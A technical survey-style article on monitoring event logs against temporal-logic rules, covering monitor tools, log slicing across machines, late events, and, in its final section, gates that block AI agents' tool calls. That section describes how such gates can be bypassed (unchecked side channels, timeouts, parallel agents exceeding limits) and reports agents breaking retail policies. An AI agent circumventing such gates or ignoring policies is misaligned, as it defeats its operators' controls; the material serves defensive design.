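| | 60,000 | 38.0 s, 13 MB | 2.5 s, 22 MB |
| | 240,000 | Over 60 s | 15.0 s, 65 MB |
| Most frequent value so far | 6,000 | 0.3 s, 10 MB | 29.9 s, 13 MB |
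| | 60,000 | 10.9 s, 22 MB | Over 60 s |
| | 240,000 | 50.8 s, 62 MB | Over 60 s |

The researchers chose the data for the join so that some values occurred very often, which makes two-table joins slow. For the second query, which counts how often each value has occurred, MonPoly was about 100 times faster on the smallest log. A company that wants the proof for a rule with counts should therefore test the speed first.

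### Decision diagrams over numbered values

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set of bit strings as a chain of yes-or-no tests, each on one bit. The diagram merges identical branches and leaves out tests that don't affect the result. The monitor DejaVu gives each data value a number when it first appears and stores sets of these numbers as BDDs.

With two bits per order, DejaVu could assign 00 to order 17 and 01 to order 18. It reserves 11 for all orders that haven't appeared yet. The diagram for `ONCE approve(o)` then needs a single test, because the approved orders are exactly those whose first bit is 0.

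When refund(19) arrives, order 19 gets the number 10. DejaVu negates the approval diagram by swapping its true and false outcomes, and the negated diagram accepts 10 and 11. The refund diagram accepts only 10. Both diagrams accept 10, so the event violates R1. Because 11 stands for every unseen order, a finite diagram can represent the infinite set of unapproved orders, and DejaVu doesn't need the safe-range restriction on negation.

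In *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, Havelund, Peled and Ulus compared DejaVu with MonPoly on three rules. The access rule requires a user to be logged in and a file to be open. The file rule allows a file to be closed only if it is open. The queue rule requires items to leave in the order they arrived.

| Rule | Events | MonPoly | DejaVu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 11,006 | 1.9 s | 3.1 s |
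| | 110,006 | 241.9 s | 6.1 s |
| | 1,100,006 | 58,455.8 s | 36.8 s |
| File | 110,004 | 7,348.7 s | 6.3 s |
| | 1,100,004 | Unfinished after 16 hours | 30.3 s |
| Queue | 5,051 | 158.3 s | 195.4 s |
| | 10,101 | 1,140.0 s | Error |

On the longest access log, DejaVu took 33 microseconds per event. MonPoly took 53 milliseconds, which would be too slow for the service. Each tenfold increase in the log's length multiplied MonPoly's time by more than 100, as expected if it goes through a growing table at every event. The logs were designed to be demanding, with many logins and file openings before any session ended or file closed, so the results give little evidence about rules whose tables stay small.

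The queue rule was harder for DejaVu because it compares pairs of items. In the worst case, a BDD for two variables can grow in proportion to the number of possible pairs. With 40 bits per variable instead of 20, DejaVu ran out of memory even on the shorter queue log. BDDs are also poorly suited to rules that test whether one value is smaller than another, because DejaVu numbers values in order of appearance rather than size.

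This numbering helps with R1. Most orders first appear in the log when a manager approves them, so nearly all the numbers in use belong to approved orders. If all of them do, the diagram only has to test whether a number is below a limit, which takes at most one test per bit, or 25 tests for 18.25 million approvals. DejaVu still has to store each order number in a separate table to find its code, so total memory keeps growing.

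R3 compresses less well because its diagram has to record which user each item came from. If there is no pattern in this, little of the diagram can be merged.

### Reusing the numbers of forgotten values

In *BDDs on the Run*, Havelund and Peled added a way for DejaVu to recycle the numbers it assigns to values. DejaVu can forget a value when every stored diagram treats it exactly like a value that has never appeared, because no later verdict can then depend on having seen it.

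In one DejaVu example, a rule allows writing only to open files. Two bits give DejaVu three usable numbers to represent files. The program opens files f1, f2 and f3, which takes all three numbers, and then closes them. When the program reopens f1, DejaVu reuses the number still in its table. When the program opens f4, no number is free, so DejaVu looks for values it can discard. Files f2 and f3 are closed, and the rule treats a closed file like one that was never opened, so f4 can take either of their numbers.

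This helps little with R1, because an approved order never becomes equivalent to an unseen one. It works for the version in which `close(o)` ends an approval, because closed orders then become equivalent to new ones. DejaVu detects this from the diagrams, so users don't have to specify which events close an order. The search is slow, so Havelund and Peled recommend running it only occasionally or when numbers are about to run out.

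### Time limits and recent measurements

Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, describes a newer monitor that also uses BDDs for data but handles time separately, as sets of intervals. Ulus compared it with DejaVu on logs of about a million events:

| Rule | DejaVu, per event | Reelay, per event |
|---|---|---|
| Access, no time limit | 19.5 μs | 15.1 μs |
| Deadlocks between programs | 36.6 μs | 4.0 μs |
| Access, time limit of 50 | 13.7 μs | 5.4 μs |
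| Access, time limit of 60 | 99.2 μs | 6.1 μs |
| Access, time limit of 70 | Unfinished | 6.5 μs |

For rules without time limits, both monitors use the same algorithm, and Ulus suggests that the programming language and BDD library may explain the difference. The results with time limits matter more for the service, whose windows last for days. DejaVu encodes elapsed time in its BDDs, and a slightly longer window made it impractical. Ulus didn't test windows of days or logs of several months, so the company would have to test those itself.

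At 15 microseconds per event, a monitor could process a day of the service's log in 75 seconds and a year in under eight hours. Reelay handles only rules about the past, and its variables can only stand for text. It also requires every timestamp to be later than the one before, so a service that handles 58 events a second and records time in whole seconds would need finer timestamps.

### One automaton for each value

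R1 treats every order separately, so a monitor can divide the log by order number and run a small automaton on each part, a technique called parametric slicing. Each automaton starts in the state "not approved" and moves to "approved" when a manager approves the order. A refund in the state "not approved" is a violation.

When refund(19) arrives, the monitor looks up the automaton for order 19 and finds none, so it creates one in the starting state, passes it the refund and reports a violation. The automata for orders 17 and 18 do nothing. Each event takes one lookup and one step, however many orders the service has handled.

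Each automaton step takes little time. On rules with time limits but no variables, Ulus measured 75 to 206 nanoseconds per event for Reelay with a fixed binary format, and 182 to 480 with the text format JSON. A larger system therefore uses most of its time and memory to find the right automaton and store all the automata. Jin, Meredith and colleagues (2011), in *Garbage Collection for Monitoring Parametric Properties*, note that the number of automata has no theoretical limit and "tends to be enormous in practice".

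An event that names only some of a rule's variables takes more work to process. Suppose the calendar rule also says that when a user closes their account, all their permissions end. The monitor has one automaton for each pair of users, so on the event close_account(Ana) it must update the automaton for every pair that includes Ana. If Ana has shared a calendar with 20 people, the monitor makes 20 updates instead of one.

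Slicing also supports fewer rules. It works best when every variable is bound by a "for all" at the front of the rule, as in R1. The approval rule contains `∃m. approve(m,o)`, but it can still be sliced by order because the rule's author can replace that part with the plain fact "some manager approved". This replacement may not be possible for a rule that compares several values inside a nested quantifier. The automaton monitor of Bauer and colleagues does support nested quantifiers over the current event, because its submonitors can start further submonitors.

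A company with dozens of rules can also save work by evaluating shared parts once. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* does this for rules without variables. If two rules contain `p ∧ q`, its monitor computes that part once per event for both. This sharing and a more compact memory layout made monitoring several rules together 6 to 12 times faster than running a separate monitor for each.

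### Explanations and events that arrive late

When a rule has several nested operators, the order number alone may not tell an employee who receives an alarm why the rule failed. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel attach a proof tree to each answer. For the refund on order 19, the tree would record that the refund is in the log and that no position up to it contains approve(19). Their tool, described in *WhyMon*, displays these trees in a graphical interface. A program with a machine-checked proof of correctness can verify each tree, so an auditor can trust a verdict without trusting the whole monitor.

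Events can also reach the monitor in the wrong order. If one server records approvals and another records refunds, a network delay could make a refund arrive before its approval, and an ordinary monitor would raise a false alarm. TimelyMon, which Reese, Castro G. Silva and Traytel developed, accepts MFOTL rules and out-of-order events, and can use several processors at once. It can't settle R1 for a refund while an earlier approval might still be on its way, so delayed events delay its verdicts.

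The example service may not need several processors. *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring* puts the capacity of a single first-order monitor at a few thousand events per second, far above the service's average of 58. The capacity figure is a rough guide, because the rule and the size of its tables affect the monitor's workload more than the number of events does.

### How cost depends on the rule

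For a fixed rule, the time per event is at most polynomial in the amount of stored data, because a table with k columns has at most nᵏ rows for n data values, and joining, merging or filtering tables takes time polynomial in their size. The exponent grows with the number of variables, so a third user variable would raise the calendar table's limit from 10¹⁰ rows to 10¹⁵.

Bauer and colleagues showed that checking a finite log against a first-order rule is PSPACE-complete when the rule is part of the input. Someone can therefore write a short log and a long rule that no known monitor could check in a reasonable time. This matters for a service that lets customers write their own rules, but hardly at all for one with five fixed rules.

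For a fixed rule, the company can ask a more precise question: can the monitor keep a join up to date in constant time when a row enters or leaves a table? Berkholz, Keppeler and Schweikardt answered this in *Answering Conjunctive Queries under Updates* (2017) for queries built from tables with ∧ and ∃. Constant time is possible if the query passes two tests:

1. For any two variables, either no table mentions both, or every table that mentions one of them also mentions the other.
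2. If the query reports a variable x, and another variable y appears in all of x's tables and at least one more, the query also reports y.

In the first test, "one of them" can be either variable, but it must be the same variable for all the tables. R3 passes both tests. Leaving aside the comparison u ≠ v, its query joins send(v,x) with a table of reads, Read(u,x). The item x appears in both tables, u and v appear in one each, and the query returns all three. With an index on x, the monitor finds the matching reads in constant time per answer.

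A small change can make the query fail. Suppose the company wants a running list of all pairs of users between whom any item has passed, but not the items themselves. The query then reports u and v but not x, so it fails the second test. Several items may connect the same two users, so the monitor can't simply drop a pair when one of those items expires.

This query fails the first test:

`∃u ∃v. (Suspended(u) ∧ Share(u,v) ∧ Flagged(v))`

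The query checks whether any suspended user shares a calendar with a user flagged for fraud. Its two variables, the suspended user and the flagged user, appear together only in the Share table, and each also appears without the other in another table. If the company suspends a user who shares calendars with 10,000 others, the monitor may have to check all 10,000. It could instead store the number of flagged contacts for each user, but then flagging one user with 10,000 contacts could change 10,000 of these numbers.

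### Lower bounds after October 2026

Complexity theorists often prove that a problem is hard by assuming that another problem is hard. One common assumption has been the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's AI had refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Some lower bounds for monitoring therefore need to be rechecked.

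Suppose a rule forbids any group of k users who all share calendars with one another. Theorists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to k. This is the best-known argument that the hypothesis's refutation invalidates, although losing it doesn't give anyone a faster monitor. The weaker claim that no single exponent is enough for every k rests on a separate assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. The hypothesis implied this assumption, so the refutation removes some support for it but doesn't disprove it.

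Other results hold even if the hypothesis about 3-SAT is false. Early verdicts and minimal memory are still undecidable, a counting argument still shows that R1 needs at least one bit per order, and the word problem is still PSPACE-complete. The word problem has no polynomial-time method if P and PSPACE differ, which is a separate question.

The lower bounds for joins depend on the online matrix-vector conjecture, which Henzinger, Krinninger and colleagues proposed in 2015. A program must multiply an n × n grid of zeros and ones by each of n lists of zeros and ones, finishing each multiplication before it sees the next list. The conjecture is that no program can do this in total time n³⁻ᵋ for any fixed ε > 0. The Share table is such a grid, and the suspended and flagged users are such lists, so a fast enough monitor for the calendar query would refute the conjecture.

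Nobody derived this conjecture from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation alone doesn't affect it. But it is unproved, as the hypothesis was. The company can safely use the two tests to find joins that take little computation, but it should be more cautious about concluding that the remaining joins will always take a lot.

### From the shape of a rule to a method

The choice depends on the operators in the rule, the variables in its events and the amount of data it has to store.

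1. Remove events that can't affect the rule. R2 can only become violated when someone makes a payment, so its monitor needs only payments.
2. If the rule contains counts, sums or future operators, start with MonPoly or VeriMon+. DejaVu and Reelay don't support future operators.
3. If every event in the rule names the same variables, use one automaton or table row per combination of values.
4. If the rule looks only at the past, compares values only for equality and uses negation freely, try BDDs.
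5. If the rule joins tables, apply the two tests and check that the monitor has an index on the shared column.
6. Measure the time per event with tables as large as they will be after a year, because an empty monitor is always fast.

If payments make up 1% of the service's events, step 1 reduces R2's input from 5 million events a day to 50,000, or one every 1.7 seconds. MonPoly could then scan the whole 24-hour table at each payment and still keep up.

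| Rule | Shape | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | One variable, named by both events | One automaton per order, or DejaVu | One lookup per approval or refund |
| R2 | A count per user in a 24-hour window | MonPoly, with only payments as input | Counting the payments in the window |
| R3 | A join on the item | An index from each item to its users | One lookup per message, but a very large table |
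| R4 | One variable and a 30-day future window | MonPoly or VeriMon+, with requests, deletions and clock events as input | Storing requests until their deadlines |

R3 is the rule for which the choice matters most, because its table is the largest and a monitor without an index has to search all of it. R4 could also run on Reelay if the company rewrites it to look back from the present:

`¬deleted(q) SINCE(30d,∞) ask_deletion(q)`

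This finds requests that are more than 30 days old and still open. It would report the same overdue request at every event until someone deletes the data, so the company would have to filter out the repeats. It would also miss a late deletion if the deletion is the first event after the deadline, which is unlikely in a log with 58 events a second.

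## Dividing the work among users and machines

At 58 events a second, one machine is enough for each of the service's rules. If the company grew to 10 million users, its log would grow by 5,800 events a second and R3's table by 2.3 TB a year, so it would probably need several machines. Slicing divides the log among them by data values, so that all the events a verdict depends on reach the same monitor. If events were assigned at random, the approval of order 17 could go to one machine and the refund to another, and the second machine would report a violation that never happened.

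### Rules that divide by a single value

Whether Ana has exceeded the limit in R2 depends only on her own payments and their times. Separate monitors that each receive one user's payments therefore give the same verdicts as a single monitor that receives everybody's. The company can do this without running 10 million programs by assigning the users to 16 machines with a hash function, which turns each user name into a number from 1 to 16.

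*Scalable Offline Monitoring* (Basin, Caronni and colleagues, 2014) gives a test on the formula that determines which machines receive each event. The rule's author picks a variable that no quantifier binds in the violation query. If every event in the query contains this variable and no event name occurs twice, each recorded event goes to exactly one machine. An event without the variable has to go to every machine, because it may matter for any value of the variable. The paper proves that the machines together then find every violation and report no false ones.

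| Rule | Events in the query | Divides by | Example of a wrong division |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | `refund(o)`, `approve(o)` | Order | By the person who acts: the approval and the refund end up apart, which causes a false alarm |
| R2 | `pay(u,p)` | User | By payment: no machine has the full count, so violations go unreported |
| R3 | `send(v,x)`, `read(u,x)` | Item | By user: the reading is in Ana's part and the sending in Ben's, so violations go unreported |
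| R4 | `ask_deletion(q)`, `deleted(q)` | Request | By month: a request in March and its deletion in April end up apart, which causes a false alarm |

The proof covers MFOTL without counts, but R2 counts each user's payments separately, so the argument about Ana still applies. R3 relates two users, and neither appears in both events, so the company can't divide the log by either user. It can divide the log by item, because the machine for item 12 receives every event in which that item is read or sent. The four rules have no variable in common, so the company has to divide the log separately for each. This requires no copying, because no event name occurs in two of the rules.

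Like filtering, slicing removes events, which can change what "previous" means in the payee rule. If Ben's payment falls between Ana's lookup and its result, a monitor for the whole log doesn't accept the name. A monitor for a slice without Ben's payment would accept it, unless the slice keeps an empty position in the payment's place. Basin and colleagues identify formulas for which a monitor can safely skip empty positions, and skipping them can make the monitor much faster. One of their examples has the same form as R4.

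### Rules that need copies

One example is the search for suspended users who share a calendar with someone flagged for fraud, written here with events instead of tables:

`ONCE suspend(u) ∧ ONCE allow(u,v) ∧ ONCE flag(v)`

No variable appears in all three events. *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring* handles such rules by dividing the log by several variables at once, using a database method called the hypercube algorithm. The company can arrange 16 machines in a grid of four rows and four columns. One hash function assigns each u to a row, and another assigns each v to a column. A permission, allow(u,v), goes to a single machine. A suspension goes to the four machines in its row, and a flag goes to the four in its column. If Ana is assigned to row 2 and Ben to column 3, the machine in row 2, column 3 receives all the events about the pair.

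Suppose there are 48,000 permissions, 1,000 suspensions and 1,000 flags a day:

| Division among 16 machines | Events sent, including copies | Events per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Without any copying, if that were possible | 50,000 | 3,125 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 | 56,000 | 3,500 |
| By u only | 65,000 | About 4,060 |

The grid adds 12% to the work, while dividing by u alone adds 30% because every flag then goes to all 16 machines. With only 10 flags a day, dividing by u would add less work than the grid. The program in *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring* therefore takes the frequency of each event as input, tries every grid that fits the number of machines, and picks the one with the lowest estimated load.

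Copying adds far more work when one kind of event supplies both variables. In `ONCE login(u) ∧ ONCE login(v)`, a login by Ana could match either `u` or `v`, so it goes to all seven machines in her row and column. Each machine receives 44% of all logins, so using 16 machines reduces the load on each by only a little more than half.

A machine can also report false violations about values that belong to another machine. Suppose the company writes `o = 17 ∧ ¬ONCE approve(o)` to check whether order 17 is still unapproved. Only the machine for order 17 receives the approval, so the other 15 would keep reporting the order as unapproved. To prevent this, the program discards any result from a machine that isn't responsible for the values in it.

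### One very active user

Hashing spreads the load evenly only if no value is much more common than the rest. Suppose half of the 48,000 permissions come from one user, who runs a public events calendar:

| Division among 16 machines | Events at the busiest machine | Events at the least busy |
|---|---|---|
| By u only | About 26,560 | About 2,560 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Grid, with the active user's permissions divided by v | About 3,560 | About 3,560 |

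The last row uses another technique from *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring*. The technique separately handles any value that accounts for more than one sixteenth of an event's occurrences. Here it spreads the active user's permissions over all 16 machines according to the other user, v. But it then has to send any suspension of the active user to every machine, and each flag to as many as five machines instead of four.

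This doesn't help with R2, where the user is the only variable to divide by. One machine has to receive all of a user's payments to count them, unless the machines exchange partial counts.

The technique requires a list of the active users, which the company can compile from old logs. When activity shifts, the monitors must pass stored tables to one another. *Adaptive Online First-Order Monitoring*, by Schneider, Basin and colleagues, presents the first parallel first-order monitor that can make these transfers while running.

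### Two years of logs at Google

The Google study of 26 billion events covered more than 35,000 computers. Its six rules concern logins and software updates, and every event in them identifies a computer. Basin, Caronni and colleagues therefore divided the log by computer into 10,000 slices. Each of 1,000 machines checked about ten slices with MonPoly.

| Rule | Whole run | Slowest slice | Most memory for one slice |
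|---|---|---|---|
| Entering credentials takes at least a second | 2 h 4 min | 46 min | 6 MB |
| Only recently updated computers may request access | 2 h 10 min | 51 min | 10 MB |
| Remote sessions last at most 24 hours | 11 h 56 min | 10 h 40 min | 510 MB |
| Computers in use update every 3 days | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 6 min | 13 MB |
| An update succeeds within 30 minutes of the download | 2 h 28 min | 1 h 1 min | 6 MB |
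| A computer skips an update only if it had one in the last 24 hours | 2 h 13 min | 48 min | 7 MB |

For each rule, checking all the slices one after another on a single machine would have taken about three weeks. The session rule was slow because a few slices were large and its nested temporal operators made large slices especially slow to check. The median slice was 61 MB, but the largest was 1.8 GB. Basin and colleagues suggest dividing large slices further, by session or by time.

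Dividing the log by time also means processing some events twice. To check the sessions that start in a given week, a machine also needs the next day's events, so the machines process a seventh of the log twice. With one-day slices, they process everything twice. Checking R4 requires events from the next 30 days, so with 90-day slices they would process a third of the log twice. Checks of R1 can be divided by time only if each slice starts with a table of all earlier approvals, which has to be computed first.

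The researchers don't report the violations, because the data were sensitive. They mention that monitoring helped show when updates were failing on certain types of computer.

### Checking large logs as they grow

The experiments in *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring* ran on one server with 24 processor cores. In the rule that was easiest to divide, all three events shared a variable. A single monitor kept its delay below a second at 10,000 events a second, but at 15,000 it reached 27 seconds. Sixteen monitors kept the delay below a second at 75,000 events a second, 7.5 times the rate that one monitor had handled. Rules whose events did not all share a variable gained less from adding monitors.

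The researchers also replayed a day of logs, containing 9.5 million events, from a Nokia study of mobile phone data at up to 5,000 times the original speed. The system handled more than 500,000 events a second, but using more than four monitors brought little improvement. A single program still had to read every event and decide where to send it.

A much slower log caused more trouble in Basin and colleagues' *Monitoring the Internet Computer* (2023). The Internet Computer is a blockchain platform whose servers, called nodes, work in groups that repeat the same operations. The researchers took three hours of its production log, 16.9 million entries or about 60 GB, and extracted 1.55 million events. That is 144 events a second, only two and a half times the example service's rate. Four of their rules applied to this log:

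| Rule | Time per event | Result on the live log |
|---|---|---|
| No node logs an error | 3.9 ms | Kept up, with short bursts of delay |
| At most two unplanned restarts per data centre in 30 minutes | 3.5 ms | Kept up, with short bursts of delay |
| Each node logs about as often as the others in its group | Unfinished after 4 hours | Fell behind after about 13 minutes |
| No rejected connections from outside the group | Unfinished after 4 hours | Fell behind immediately |

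The two rules that failed compute something for every node at every event, and the production system had ten times as many nodes as the test systems. The researchers used the program from *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring* to divide the work among monitors, which helped, but not enough. They suspect the number of positions in the log was the problem, since each monitor still has to process every position, even an empty one.

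### Late and missing events

*Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems*, by Basin, Gras and colleagues, describes monitors that read from several servers in parallel, which avoids the bottleneck of sending everything through one program. The order of events is then partly unknown. If two servers each record ten events in the same second, there are 184,756 ways to merge the two sequences, and a rule might hold for some of them and fail for others. To avoid checking them all, the method requires a shared clock, which can be coarse, and allows only rules whose verdicts don't depend on the order of events with the same timestamp.

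R1 treats an approval just before a refund differently from one just after it. The company can remove this dependence on order by also accepting `EVENTUALLY[0,0] approve(o)`, which allows an approval with the same timestamp as the refund. The Google study used the same technique in its formulas.

Events can also arrive out of order. *POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) presents a monitor that processes each event on arrival and gives a verdict as soon as no missing event could change it. In the paper's example, anyone who issues a ticket must not issue another in the next 100 milliseconds. Each event has a sequence number, so the monitor can detect when one is missing.

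| Number, in order of arrival | Time | Ticket issued by | New verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | Alice | |
| 2 | 92 ms | Bob | |
| 3 | 155 ms | Charlie | Alice's ticket is fine |
| 5 | 180 ms | Bob | Bob's first ticket breaks the rule |
| 6 | 503 ms | Charlie | Bob's second ticket is fine |
| 4 | 167 ms | Charlie | Charlie's first ticket breaks the rule, the one at 167 ms is fine |

Bob's violation is final even though event 4 is missing, because no event can undo it. Charlie's first ticket stays undecided until event 4 arrives, because event 4 could be (and is) another ticket from Charlie.

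In *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) prove that a monitor can safely give verdicts while some data is missing. Their monitor treats each statement as true, false or unknown, and filling a gap can change "unknown" to "true" or "false" but never reverses a verdict. Their prototype handled hundreds of events a second, and POLÍMON is significantly faster. Both use registers, which are less expressive than full first-order logic.

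The same reasoning applies to the service's rules when earlier events may still be on their way:

| Rule | The monitor can decide at once | The monitor has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A refund with a recorded approval is allowed | A refund without one |
| R2 | A fourth payment in 24 hours is a violation | A payment that appears to be within the limit |
| R3 | Sending an item read from another user's files is a violation | Sending an item with no such reading on record |
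| R4 | A request with a recorded deletion in time is settled | A request without one after 30 days |

To end the monitor's wait for events, each server can regularly send a watermark, a message giving a time before which it has no more events to send. The monitor can reach a verdict on a refund from 09:06 once every server's watermark has passed 09:06. This takes little memory, since a 30-second delay leaves only about 1,740 events waiting. The larger problem is that the monitor must wait for the slowest server. If one server loses its connection for two hours, every refund without a recorded approval stays undecided for that time.

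Some stream-processing systems instead discard events that arrive more than a fixed number of positions late. For the service, a limit of 1,000 positions is about 17 seconds. If an approval arrives later than that, the monitor never receives it and raises a false alarm. Without a limit, a lost event leaves a permanent gap, and the verdicts that depend on it stay unknown until a person investigates.

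### Agents that work in parallel

An agent choosing its next step often can't wait for late events. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) defines a rule language for agents that exchange messages. Each rule belongs to the agent that makes the decision and can depend only on that agent's own events and on events that a chain of messages connects to the decision.

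In Bollig's example, one agent tests a software change, a second checks its security and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The Committer's condition on the tests is:

`@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) SINCE status = passed)`

The operator @TestRunner evaluates the part in brackets at the latest testing agent event visible to the Committer. A further condition checks that the result is for the version now up for merging, so a pass for an older version doesn't count.

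Suppose the tests pass and the Committer receives this result. A later test fails, but the message about it is still on its way when the Committer decides. The condition holds, so the Committer merges the change. A monitor that read a central log, ordered by sending time, would have blocked the merge.

To evaluate such conditions, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events of every other agent are visible to it. It also stores the truth values of all parts of the rules at each of those agents' latest visible event. Every message carries the sender's list and truth values. If the Committer has a count of 4 for the testing agent and receives a message with a count of 6, it replaces the stored values with the newer ones. It ignores the testing agent's values in a delayed message with a count of 3 because they are older than the ones it has. A proof checked in Lean shows that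 the result always matches the definition of the rule.

For the four agents in the example, this takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 KB to each message. The added data grows with the number of agents, from 1.1 KB for two agents to 17 KB for 32 in a test with 16 conditions.

The language has no time windows and can't quantify over orders or users, so it can't express R1 for every order at once. Placing the operators also takes care. Three times, Bollig asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to write a workflow with a similar condition. All three final versions were correct, but one run first put SINCE outside the @ operator, which made the rule follow the wrong agent's history. Codex's own tests exposed the mistake.

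A company that uses such rules has to decide when the withdrawal of an approval takes effect. Suppose a manager withdraws the approval of order 17 while another agent is about to pay the refund. If the withdrawal takes effect when it reaches that agent, a refund paid before then is allowed, although a later audit of the central log will show the refund after the withdrawal. If it takes effect when the manager sends it, the agent has to request confirmation before every refund, and the manager must not be able to withdraw the approval between the confirmation and the payment.

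## Blocking actions with the rule checkers built for AI agents

A monitor that only reports violations can wait for a late approval before checking whether a refund broke a rule. To prevent violations, the company needs a gate, which is a monitor that holds each proposed action until it determines whether to allow it. The customer has to wait while the gate holds the action. The gate also needs some control over the events in the rule. It has this control for R1 to R3, but only partly for R4.

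### Refusing an action or causing one

The violation query for R1, `refund(o) ∧ ¬ONCE approve(o)`, can have an answer only when the agent makes a refund, so a gate that blocks every unapproved refund prevents every violation of R1. A gate can also enforce R2 by blocking a fourth payment, and R3 by stopping the agent from sending the item. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) builds on Fred Schneider's work from 2000, in which a monitor enforces a safety property by halting the run at the first forbidden action.

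R4 is also a safety property, but halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing. If Ana asks for a deletion on 1 March and the agent does nothing for 30 days, the service breaks R4 without taking any action that a gate could refuse. To enforce R4, the company's software has to carry out the deletion itself. It needs a clock and permission to run the deletion tool, and it should start a few days early in case the first attempt fails.

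| Rule | Event the software can refuse | Event the software can cause | Events it can only observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Refund | None | Approval |
| R2 | Payment | None | Passing of time |
| R3 | Sending an item | None | None needed |
| R4 | None that helps | Deletion | Deletion request, passing of time |
| R5 | None that helps | Answer | Complaint |

In principle the software could also create the missing approval for R1, but that would defeat the purpose of the rule.

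No monitor can ever report a violation of R5, but software can satisfy it by answering every complaint within a week. An automatic "we have received your complaint" reply might satisfy the formula without helping the customer.

A gate can enforce a rule by refusal alone if the rule's violation query requires a current event that the gate can refuse and everything else in the query concerns the present or the past. If all the rules meet this condition, they can't conflict, because an agent that takes no action breaks none of them. A query that concerns only the past may still not meet it. For example, a customer can enter the list of those who have had no security notice in 30 days simply because time passes, without any event that the gate could refuse.

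R4 and the rule about legal holds cannot both be enforced unless a hold releases the service from the deadline, because the software controls neither deletion requests nor holds.

No program can decide for every first-order rule whether software can enforce it. If S is a statement about events that the software can only observe, the software can enforce the rule `ALWAYS ¬S` only if no events can make S true. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can decide this for every S.

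### Attempted and completed actions

Suppose the agent tries to refund order 18 without approval, and the gate blocks the request. Five minutes later a manager approves the refund, and the agent tries again. A monitor for the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved refund" correctly reports a violation from the first attempt onwards. If the gate blocks every action while the monitor reports a violation, it will also block the legitimate second request.

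Ferrando recommends a gate that checks only whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened. The R1 query works this way because it checks for an approval at each refund. Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal would be a mistake, because that would also erase approvals. For R2, the gate should count only completed payments. If it also counted refused attempts, an agent that kept retrying could keep its user over the limit indefinitely.

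Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every violation of a safety rule under four conditions:

1. Every action that has an effect passes through the gate.
2. The system checks and carries out actions one at a time, so the gate always knows which actions are complete.
3. The gate refuses every action that would break the rule, and no action can proceed without its answer.
4. If the gate refuses an action or fails to answer, the action doesn't run.

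The proof is by induction on the actions in the run. The rule holds at the start, before any action has taken place. A refused action changes nothing, and the gate releases an action only if the rule still holds with that action included.

A company can easily break these conditions without noticing. If employees can also pay refunds through the payment provider's website, those refunds bypass the gate. If the company lets actions through when the monitor times out, they go unchecked whenever the monitor is too slow. More subtly, parallel agents can exceed a payment limit. Suppose Ana has made two payments today, and two agents each propose another at once. Each check counts two completed payments and allows a third, so Ana ends up with four. To prevent this, the gate has to reserve a place under the limit before it releases a payment and give the place back if the payment fails.

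Ferrando tested the approach on seven scripted runs with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked approvals and their timing, and another checked the destination and text of reports. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed all 28 safe ones, but each monitor alone missed two unsafe requests. The software around the monitors adds some delay even when the monitors respond immediately. In that case, a tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without a monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight.

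### Rules that look mainly at the current call

Each rule in AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, combines a trigger, a test and a response. For a cap on payments, the trigger is a payment call, the test is whether the amount exceeds $500, and the response is to stop the call. The computation this check needs doesn't depend on the length of the log or the number of users. But to enforce R1, the test has to look up a record of approvals that another program keeps. Xiao and colleagues place another tool, Progent, in a separate group of tools that track data and privileges to stop hijacked agents.

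In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their own tool with AgentSpec. They wrote tau-bench's retail and airline policies as AgentSpec rules and tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3. The share of runs that followed the policies rose from 37.8% without a safeguard to 82.3% with AgentSpec. Some agents still retrieved order details without first checking the customer's identity. AgentSpec's own developers might have achieved better results, since a competing team wrote these rules.

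Nils Palumbo and colleagues (2026) instead write policies in Datalog, a database language with recursive rules. For R1, such a policy could store approve(17) as a fact and, when the agent proposes refund(17), permit the call if that fact exists. With an index on the order number, the check takes one lookup however long the log is, although the stored facts grow as R1's table does. Recursion also suits chains of delegation. But as Xiao and colleagues point out, these policies have no temporal operators, and each check only permits or denies a call. They can require an earlier event but not a later one, so they can't express R4.

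### Automata with stored values and counters

Xiao and colleagues' own tool, ContrAgent, reduces each event to a list of yes-or-no facts. It grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where two of its three authors work, so those two have a commercial interest in the results.

One of their example rules requires an approval before a refund and limits the refund to $42. Suppose the approval has occurred and the agent proposes a refund of $50. ContrAgent makes the following check:

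1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It tests whether the call is a refund and whether the amount is at most $42, using the call, stored values called context keys, and counters.
3. It updates the rule's formula with the results. Here the formula becomes false, because $50 is over the limit.
4. It refuses the call, removes it from the monitored history and tells the agent which rule it would have broken.

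The formula contains all the information the monitor needs about earlier events, so the time per check doesn't grow with the log. The median check took 0.1 to 0.6 milliseconds with up to 65 rules. Memory grows with the number of sessions. If each of the service's 100,000 users has a session with 50 rules, and each rule needs two stored formulas of 200 bytes each, the total is 2 GB.

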